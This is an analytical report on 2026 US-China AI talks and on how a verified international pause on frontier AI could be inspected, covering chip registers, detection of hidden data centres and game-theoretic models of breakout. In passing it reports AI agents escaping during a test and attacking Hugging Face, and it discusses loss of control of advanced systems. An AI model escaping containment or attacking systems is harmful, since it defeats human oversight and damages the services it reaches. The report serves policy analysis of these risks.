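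Chip controls show little about whether Washington sees a shared danger, because a government would want them whether it feared Chinese accidents or only defeat. Washington's plans for American compute are more informative. In the briefing where he announced joint guardrails, Trump promised to keep pushing for new data centres at home and said he would not let American companies build them abroad. Data centres also serve customers, so the policy doesn't prove that he would reject a pause, but it gives no sign that he is preparing for one.

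### What Beijing says and does

Xi has spoken about human control more consistently than Trump. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes as a forum for AI governance, he called for keeping AI "always under human control". He made the same appeal in Washington in September. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the official Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

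Other officials combine this with complaints about American policy. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI on 13 November and opposed treating technology as a security matter too readily, presumably referring to chip controls. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, welcomed the dialogue with Washington but wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, which is close to what Kratsios rejects. The two governments may therefore agree on a danger but disagree about who should write the rules.

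The most detailed Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Its early October article appears as 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue?"). It cites a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that the September round had been too short for specifics. The article proposes three subjects for November:

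- The two sides would grade AI risks and agree which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.
- They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow if a government failed to report.
- They would give China a full part in AI discussions and let more countries be heard.

The second subject goes further than a hotline because it includes consequences for failing to report. The article argues that without reports there will be no record of past cases from which to learn how the danger develops. It also says both governments would need to hear at once about escaped and uncontrolled models. This is much closer to the concerns of American safety researchers than general appeals for human control are. But it is a media account's proposal, not a negotiating offer, and it doesn't mention building more slowly.

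In late August a CCTV post had already set out two principles for the talks. Both sides should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should show that any rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks the second demand is easier to meet than it sounds. Several state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That view is somewhat generous, because the most important American rules are in a federal framework that the administration had not published.

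According to the same report, Beijing has a selfish reason to care, because the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The report suggests that Party leaders probably think they can manage Chinese laboratories, and that they most fear an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable system under pressure from investors. This is an inference about private beliefs, but it fits the Chinese demand that Washington deal with its own companies first.

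If the inference is right, Beijing's fear gives it a strong reason to want American restraint but a weaker one to accept limits itself. A follower also gives up little by calling for control, and doing so wins goodwill abroad and puts pressure on the leader. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader is more willing to pause than the follower, yet in 2026 the United States resisted limits while China, the follower, called for control. One explanation is that the leader in the model can pause and still expect to win, whereas a real halt would postpone the victory American officials want.

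China's actions are also hard to reconcile with what it says about the danger. Open-weight models are central to the country's global AI strategy, and in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released another, Kimi K3. Once people have downloaded such a model, neither the company nor the government can recall it. Some experts thought Xi hinted in his speech at the launch that Beijing might restrict open models if they became a security problem. Such a restriction would have a real commercial cost, so it would be much better evidence that Beijing is afraid than another speech would be.

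"Human control" may also mean different things in Washington and Beijing. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has found that Chinese sources define loss of control in many ways. A government might use the phrase "human control" to mean that a person must approve a missile launch, that companies must obey the state, or that researchers must be able to switch off a system smarter than they are. Only the last meaning supports the argument for halting superintelligence, so the grading exercise in the Yuyuan Tantian article could matter more than the hotline.

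### Calls to go further

The strongest pressure to slow down has come from inside the AI industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which warned that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control AI. They asked the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. The letter did not describe how a slowdown would work, but OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

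Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for industry coordination and global cooperation in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist has also supported coordinating a slowdown if safety measures need more time. Both companies paused training new models after the July incidents, but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

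Companies would behave this way if they wanted to stop only when their rivals did, but also if they expected no agreement and found it useful to ask for one. Their endorsement is still valuable to a government, because if a president proposed a pause, these companies could not easily accuse the president of inventing the danger. It is weaker evidence about China, whose laboratories face different pressures.

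Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five goals for the two governments. By late November, the governments had achieved one of them in outline.

| Proposal | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | The presidents agreed to an incident channel, without publicly defining an incident |
| A definition of the security threats that would justify slowing down | No definition announced, although Yuyuan Tantian put risk grading on its list for November |
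| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits with another round due, but pacing is not among its stated subjects |
| A joint declaration that both sides should publish research on aligning and controlling AI | No declaration announced, although Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing methods |
| A joint presidential statement on misalignment and loss of control | Separate accounts from each government, and Trump's promise of joint guardrails |

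The fourth proposal follows most directly from self-interest. If an uncontrolled Chinese system would harm Americans, then an American laboratory that keeps a good method of controlling AI to itself leaves its own country in danger. The Center for American Progress thinks publishing such methods might be worthwhile even if China published nothing in return. The argument is sound for methods that only prevent disasters, but weaker for methods that also make a system more useful, because those would help a rival compete.

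The Caixin article, by Gilad Abiri, proposes a more modest next step: the two governments would discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has already mentioned testing before release, so this may be the easiest subject to agree on. But rules about release would leave companies free to build whatever they liked internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, not after a public release.

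Some Americans want to go much further. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would bind only the United States, so it would answer Bessent's objection only if China adopted a similar one.

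### Why the sceptics expect little more

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the unequal-race models, too, a follower that close has the most reason to keep going. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

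Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more comfortable with talks because he is confident in the American lead. This suggests that Washington might become less willing to talk if its lead narrowed. If the lead widened, however, Beijing might see the talks as a way of locking in its defeat.

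Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, doubts that Beijing wants results. He says its aim in the wider relationship is to keep the conversation going, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. That would explain the lack of concrete gains from three summits, but American reluctance would explain it equally well. On AI, Chinese state media have suggested more specific obligations than American officials have.

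Events since September mostly support McGuire. The Shenzhen meeting added an unwritten understanding on military AI and a promise of unspecified guardrails. But the Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* was too pessimistic in arguing that American chip controls would prevent progress on an international safety regime. The two governments have since begun a dialogue, even as Washington tightened those controls. The essay may still be right about any measure that requires one side to open its data centres to the other.

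### Is the perceived danger rising?

Roussel and colleagues claim that governments increasingly see advanced AI as dangerous, which would bring a pause closer. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and governments have since reversed some of the policies involved. Britain brought governments and companies together at Bletchley Park in 2023, and a network of national AI safety institutes followed. By early 2025, contrary to the trend of 2023, the new Trump administration was putting less emphasis on safety, as the Cairo Review essay records.

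The evidence from 2026 is better and partly supports the claim. AI was a minor subject between the two governments in May, but there was an agreed channel in September and a promise of guardrails in November. The American government also began to delay models that it had previously let companies release freely. Perceived danger has therefore risen during 2026, though unsteadily and from a low level.

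American and Chinese officials talk about hacking, bioweapons, escaped AI agents and weapons that fire without human approval. A government can take all of these dangers seriously and still believe that its own laboratories will manage to control superintelligence. It would then want hotlines and tests but would keep racing. A pause requires leaders to believe that continuing to build is itself too likely to end in catastrophe, and no public statement by Trump or Xi goes that far.

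Surveys of AI researchers would not necessarily persuade either government. A government that accepted their usual median estimate of extinction risk, about 5 per cent, would reach the break-even point only if it considered a catastrophe 19 times as bad as winning is good. A leader can therefore accept that estimate and reach either conclusion.

American voters seem more worried than their government. The Pew survey from February showed unease about the speed of AI, and in the November midterms voters in both parties opposed unrestricted data-centre growth. Some of that opposition is about noise and pollution, but it still makes restraint less risky for American politicians than it was. Chinese leaders face no such elections, and their concern for public order probably influences them more than polls would.

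Much of the change followed the agent escapes, which makes it fragile. If companies learn to contain their agents, both governments could give AI safety less priority after a few quiet months, even as the systems become more capable. Another serious escape could make it a higher priority again, especially if it spread across the Pacific. But a government that suspected sabotage might race harder instead, and whether it believed the other side's explanation could depend on what the two had agreed about the channel beforehand.

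## What would inspectors have to check, and have rivals allowed such inspection before?

The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own accidents. A verified pause would require much more, because each side would need good evidence that nobody in the other country was training a more capable model in a known or hidden data centre. Two proposals describe how to get that evidence. A draft treaty from November 2025 would halt development once governments adopted it, while a 2026 scenario called Plan A would let development continue under supervision until 2035.

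### A treaty built on counting chips

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. At first only those two would sit on its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would coordinate the inspections.

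The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training | Above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
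| Other training | Below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Running a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only at declared, monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the monitored training threshold and two years to reach the banned one. The banned threshold is below the compute used to train frontier models, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous. The technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

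A developer planning a run in the monitored band would submit its code, its data and an estimate of how much computation the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if it saw worrying abilities.

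To make these limits checkable, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared site. It would hand over a register of its chips and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's consent. A broken chip would count as working until officials had overseen its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely.

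Monitors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. A few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce them, and two or three firms make most of the specialised memory. China's chip industry is the main exception, and American inspectors would need access to it.

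Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, so inspectors would also have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one for users (inference). They would combine cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, operators' declarations, and repeat runs of declared work. If these checks gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

The most contentious articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer design behind today's language models alone cut it by a factor of about seven. The draft would therefore restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered sites and on faster AI chips. Officials would interview researchers,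 track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum.

A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, so while it has only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap in a treaty meant for countries that don't trust each other, even though a refusal would alarm the other side and both would keep gathering intelligence. Giving each country a fixed number of inspections that the other could not veto would close the gap.

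Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they offer a staged version that starts with transparency measures. They kept the same thresholds in a 2026 conference version.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would let development continue for longer. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario.

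Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team behind the plan calls it a "verified slowdown", a term that fits the first six years. During the early 2030s, companies would keep training stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raised together. Only the period from 2035 to 2040 would be a verified pause.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains the checks in *Introducing Plan A*. Both governments would jointly control the supply of new chips by telling factories to sell only to licensed customers and sending auditors to make sure they did. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres. Finally, they would gather nearly all chips into licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could see what the other country was doing.

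The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In a country with two million chips, it would miss 30,000, enough to fill several secret data centres. The estimate is a modelling judgement rather than a measurement. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty" about them.

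Factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and submit to inspection. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this with the long-standing regulation of foods such as eggs and milk. The comparison is reasonable for the burden on businesses, but less so for inspection by a rival power, which food producers don't face.

Under Plan A, engineers would have more time to develop monitoring tools, but inspectors would have a harder job. Scher and colleagues want to pause before AI can automate much of AI research, because after that point governments would have to police inference as well as training. Under Plan A, very large numbers of expert-level systems would already be running when the pause began. Inspectors would have to know what those systems were working on, including whether any were designing a successor.

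The two plans also treat research differently. Plan A includes measures to slow progress in algorithms but, as Gan notes, relies heavily on making research transparent. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that free exchange of ideas could lead to a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if Chinese and American officials watched each other's laboratories, both governments would learn such a method and either could use it in secret. Openness therefore helps governments verify a pause while discoveries are small, but a large enough discovery would give both the means to cheat.

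### What can inspectors check now?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by the cooperation they need. A country can use satellites and other intelligence tools without its rival's help. Other methods require the rival to admit inspectors, and the rest depend on agreements about the hardware. The methods become less ready to use in roughly that order.

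| What inspectors want to know | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellites, power use, public records | Available now |
| How many chips a declared site holds | Counting, serial numbers, cameras | Available once the host admits inspectors |
| Where new chips go | Monitors at factories, sales records | Mostly available, but untried between rivals |
| Whether declared chips are training a model | On-site inspectors, network limits, repeat runs | Needs a year or two of development, perhaps more |
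| The same, without inspectors on site | Secure monitoring built into chips | Several years away |
| Whether small hidden sites exist | Sales records, informants, challenge inspections | Unreliable |
| Whether anyone has found a better algorithm | Interviews, embedded auditors, whistleblowers | Unreliable |

Researchers already find large data centers without official access. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI studied Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which it puts at 691 megawatts. Epoch estimated the site's computing capacity from land-use maps, gas turbine permits and aerial pictures of cooling equipment. Permits may be harder to obtain in China, but satellites can photograph cooling equipment there too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures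 as one independent check among several, because company statements and permits alone are not enough.

Smaller sites are much easier to hide. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so 10,000 chips need about 14 megawatts, a fiftieth of Meta's total. The table combines Scher and colleagues' rough judgements about detection with the time each site would need for a training run, assuming that training speed is proportional to the number of chips.

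| H100s at a hidden site | How hard to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 320 years |

A site with 1,000 chips, which inspectors might well miss, could therefore break the treaty's limit within two weeks, but it would need 32 years for a training run a thousand times larger. That delay is reassuring only if algorithms don't improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same site could match the 32-year run in about seven weeks. The case for restricting research rests largely on this calculation, but research is the activity inspectors are least able to observe.

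*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites immediately. Learning what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is to slow the connections between them. During training, groups of chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the whole model. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 28 hours to cross a link of 10 megabytes per second. Answers to users are tiny by comparison, so a slow link hardly affects them. Slowing connections is less effective against training methods that need less communication, which explains why the draft treaty would restrict research on training across scattered sites.

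Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If they repeated one task in a thousand, a country that falsely declared 1,000 tasks would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, and one that falsely declared 5,000 would almost certainly be caught. But a match proves only that the declared program ran. Inspectors would still have to understand the program well enough to know it wasn't training a model, and reading it might reveal the company's methods.

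Estimates differ on when all this could work. Alexander says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years, though he has recommended grants to organisations developing it and may be inclined to optimism. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years to develop chips that can report reliably on their own use, and another one to two years to retrofit existing chips. The two estimates concern different tools, so both could be right. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft on MIRI's website, calls AI verification an emerging field and invites experts to point out errors in the draft.

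A country can show inspectors that a declared data centre is following the rules, but it can't show them every place where an undeclared one might be. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Harack and co-authors at the Oxford Martin School, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main obstacles, and better tools inside declared sites would not remove it. The report still describes AI verification as potentially workable, and its survey covers methods that involve people as well as hardware.

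Tracking researchers may be the best way to find hidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common view that only a few hundred are essential. Foreign intelligence would probably notice if dozens of well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to a military site, but a handful of unknown researchers working on a new algorithm with ordinary computers could easily escape attention.

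### Why is arms control rare?

Arms races are expensive and dangerous, yet rivals seldom agree to limit them. In Gan's summary, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that this is because the transparency that assures a rival of compliance can also threaten the security of the country that provides it. An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also learn where the weapons are, how they work and how to destroy them. If any inspection thorough enough to satisfy one country would expose more than the other will accept, both will go on arming even though they would prefer a limit.

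Gan's own model counts the resources that monitoring takes and leaves this security cost out. The break-even model from the LessWrong post can include it. Let *k* be the harm a country suffers by opening itself to inspection, on the scale where winning the race is worth 1. Pausing is then the better choice when the country's confidence in its rival exceeds

*p* > ((1 − *q*)*W* + *k*) / (*qD*)

With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, as before, the required confidence rises quickly with the harm.

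| Harm from inspection, *k* | Confidence needed at a 20% risk | Confidence needed at a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 59% |

Suppose light inspection causes a harm of 0.1 and leaves each country 60 per cent confident in the other, while intrusive inspection causes a harm of 0.9 and leaves each 90 per cent confident. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, light inspection supports a pause because a country needs only 50 per cent confidence, but intrusive inspection does not, because it raises the confidence needed to 94 per cent. More inspection can therefore prevent an agreement that less inspection would have sustained. At a 30 per cent risk, either kind would support a pause, so countries that fear a catastrophe more can accept more intrusive inspection.

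### Data centres with military customers

AI fits Coe and Vaynman's account well because the same chips can answer customers' questions, analyse intelligence and train a new model. An inspector checking for training might therefore come across company algorithms, private conversations or military plans. The leading country has more technical secrets to lose, and Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would give up America's lead and could leak sensitive information.

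A rival could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage of the treaty, because chips in a few known places are easier to disable if a country starts a breakout. But a defence ministry might want to hide some of its chips for the same reason.

Several measures would limit what inspectors learn. Operators could keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that inspectors would not need access to the rest. Inspectors could examine code on the premises and leave without copies or storage devices, and the host could reject any inspector it suspected of spying. Instruments outside the building could measure power, heat and network traffic, which reveal something about the kind of work under way but little about its content. Operators might eventually use cryptographic proofs to show that they had run a permitted program, without disclosing the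 program itself, but producing such proofs currently takes far more computation than running the program.

For military and intelligence sites, the draft treaty would allow more automated checks and give foreigners less access. This may be the only version that generals would accept, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries could find it unfair. Inspection would also be lightest where a government would be most likely to hide a breakout. If the two sides could not agree on a method for such a site, they could limit the number of chips there or switch some off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without learning what it was used for. But the owner loses the use of the chip, and armed forces that increasingly depend on AI would resist giving up many.

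Inspectors could often check a pause without seeing the secrets most worth protecting, which is harder with most other AI rules. They would mainly need to know that no large training run is taking place, whereas enforcing a safety standard would require them to study the new model itself.

### What happened when rivals tried inspection?

Fear of nuclear war helped produce inspections. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher, Finke notes. Finke argues that because governments believed in the danger, they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they might otherwise have rejected as costly or intrusive. The agency now monitors over 700 declared facilities and has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, so continuous inspection of a civilian industry is possible. But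 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states without nuclear weapons must accept full inspection. The treaty is therefore better evidence of how great powers inspect weaker countries than of how they inspect each other.

Fear at first led the two superpowers to accept only limits that each could check from a distance. Their 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. The Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. The 1972 SALT I agreement relied on satellites and other remote surveillance, which both sides promised not to interfere with. The two countries did not agree to inspectors at missile plants until 1987, 25 years after the Cuban missile crisis.

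That agreement was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. These missiles could strike with so little warning that they made a crisis more dangerous for everyone, so the treaty is a good example of shared danger as a motive. According to Scher and colleagues, for 13 years inspectors could watch the gates of designated former missile plants, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and in some cases x-ray them, but they could not enter the plants. A missile is too big to take out unnoticed, so inspectors at the gate could learn a lot about compliance and very little about missile design. Coe and Vaynman would expect inspection to succeed under those conditions.

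The START I treaty of 1991 went further. Each side agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which meant retiring over 4,000 warheads. The two countries exchanged the coordinates of their weapons sites and shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted in test flights, and any equipment needed to read it. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Rivals can therefore accept a great deal of openness about their most important weapons.

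But shared danger doesn't fully explain either treaty. The threat of nuclear war had existed for decades, but the relationship between Moscow and Washington changed in the late 1980s. Inspections have since stopped, even though nuclear war would be no less terrible. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START, the last successor to START I, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, as Alexander notes.

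Sceptics of a pause cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors. While it was in force, the Soviet Union secretly expanded a biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 residents. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the programme until 1992. The work continued even though it had killed Soviet citizens and an epidemic would have endangered both superpowers.

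Mistrust may be part of the explanation. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders thought the same, the two countries were in a stag hunt without the confidence to pause, and inspection might have helped. But Soviet leaders may have wanted an advantage, in which case inspection would have helped only by exposing them. The case shows that a shared danger and a signed treaty are not enough to secure a pause, but we can't tell from it which game the two countries were playing.

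Later attempts to add inspections to the convention faced the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that it would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, so an inspector has to see a lot before ruling out weapons work.

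A frontier data centre, like a missile plant, is large, expensive and hard to hide. But inspecting one would raise problems similar to those of inspecting a biological laboratory, because the same equipment can do legitimate and forbidden work, and much of what an inspector would need to see is valuable. Large training runs are therefore the most promising target for inspection, and algorithms are the least promising.

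In other ways AI is harder than either. Anyone who smuggles out a trained model can run as many copies as their chips allow, whereas a smuggled missile is still only one missile. The superpowers were also limiting weapons they already had in large numbers, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much, but a single hidden superintelligence might. The nuclear industry under inspection was also mostly military, whereas an AI agreement would put foreign inspectors inside some of the world's most valuable private companies.

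The IAEA's experience also suggests that inspectors need help to find hidden sites. The agency uncovered undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea with help from its members' intelligence services. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on the same services, so Washington and Beijing would each have to decide how much of its spying to reveal to prove that the other had cheated. They would also have far less time to work out such arrangements than their Cold War predecessors did, since Plan A allows three years from its publication to the signing of an agreement.

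## What would stop either side from cheating, and for how long?

For a pause to hold, inspectors would have to catch enough violations, soon enough, that neither government thought cheating was worth the risk, but they would not have to catch every one. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how good inspection must be to deter cheating, what each country would pay for it, and how both change as a pause goes on.

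A breakout is a secret advance in AI capability by a country that has promised to pause. The response window is the time the other country has to detect the breakout and respond before it succeeds. Detecting it later may provide good evidence of bad faith, but it would be too late to protect anyone.

### The cheat's gamble

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring to the follower. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or break out without seeing the other's choice. If only one breaks out and inspectors discover it within the response window, the other can restart its own programme, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. If inspectors don't discover it in time, the breakout succeeds.

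The example gives both countries the same payoffs, before the cost of monitoring.

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival never answers | *T* | 3.2 |
| Both pause | *C* | 2.5 |
| Both race | *R* | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | *S* | 0.6 |

Here *C* is the value of cooperating, not the cost of catastrophe as in the model of unequal rivals. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one advances while the other pauses, in which case the one that advances gets all 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and advancing while the other pauses is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.

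Without inspection, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. A pause is hard to sustain here because both governments fear the race but think they could get away with advancing alone. By the same formula, if advancing alone carried a risk above 34 per cent, even a successful attempt would be worth less than 2.5. The game would then be a stag hunt, and inspectors would only have to reassure each side that the other had stopped.

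If its rival is keeping its promise, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 by doing the same. Breaking out yields 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1.0 if somebody does. A cheat therefore stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5, and cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or 32 per cent. This means inspection can deter cheating even if it would fail to catch most attempts in time.

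An agreement that only just meets Gan's test removes the temptation to cheat, but it offers little protection against a leader who cheats anyway, whether through recklessness or miscalculation. At a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a breakout still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. At the example's prices, this would cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

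### What is inspection worth to each side?

Suppose that during a breakout inspectors would make *m* findings a month on average, and that the response window is *w* months long. The chance that they discover the breakout in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). Let *η* be what each country pays per unit of *m*, which is 27 in the example. An agreement can hold if there is a level of monitoring that satisfies

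*ξ* / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*, where *ξ* = ln((*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*))

*ξ* measures the temptation to break out. It would be zero if an unanswered breakout were worth no more than cooperation, and it is 0.383 here. The left-hand limit is the least monitoring that deters a breakout, and it rises as the window gets shorter. The right-hand limit is the most monitoring a country will pay for, because a country would rather race than spend everything it gains from cooperation on inspectors. If the countries differ, *m* must satisfy both limits for each one.

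To deter a breakout when the window is 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. That much monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 it would get by racing. Neither country would accept an *m* above 0.056. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gains from the agreement.

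Passing the test shows that a pause can hold, but both governments will still race if each expects the other to cheat, as in a stag hunt.

### Why does time run out?

The follower in the example is six months behind, yet it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of its progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it contributes less and less as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own research. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, catching up would take

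ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time imply a *u* of about 3.9 and a *δ* of about 13 per cent. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first.

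A pause freezes the models, but companies can keep buying chips. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. Because quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, research capacity doubles every year. A breakout in the second year therefore starts from the same gap as one launched on the first day, but with at least twice the research capacity. The follower closes the gap sooner, so the window shrinks.

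| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each country of enough inspection | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

At month 18.9, the loss exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. The leader's models are still as far ahead as they were at the start, so a government that watched only the capability gap would think its position was just as safe.

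The shrinking window also means that inspectors can't work to a fixed standard. If an agreement required them to find any breakout within a year, a discovery after ten months would comply, but a follower that broke out in month 12 would already have drawn level after 8.61 months.

Two of these assumptions probably make the window shrink too fast. The first is that compute keeps growing at the same rate, which would make it 64 times larger after three years and about a thousand times larger after five. Companies that could not train new models would have less reason to buy so many chips, and Gan acknowledges that a pause could change investment. Governments could also limit the supply directly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that so few factories make advanced AI chips that governments could halt production altogether. If the stock of chips were fixed, the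 window in Gan's model would stop shrinking, though better algorithms could still shorten it in practice, and customers would have to do without the extra capacity.

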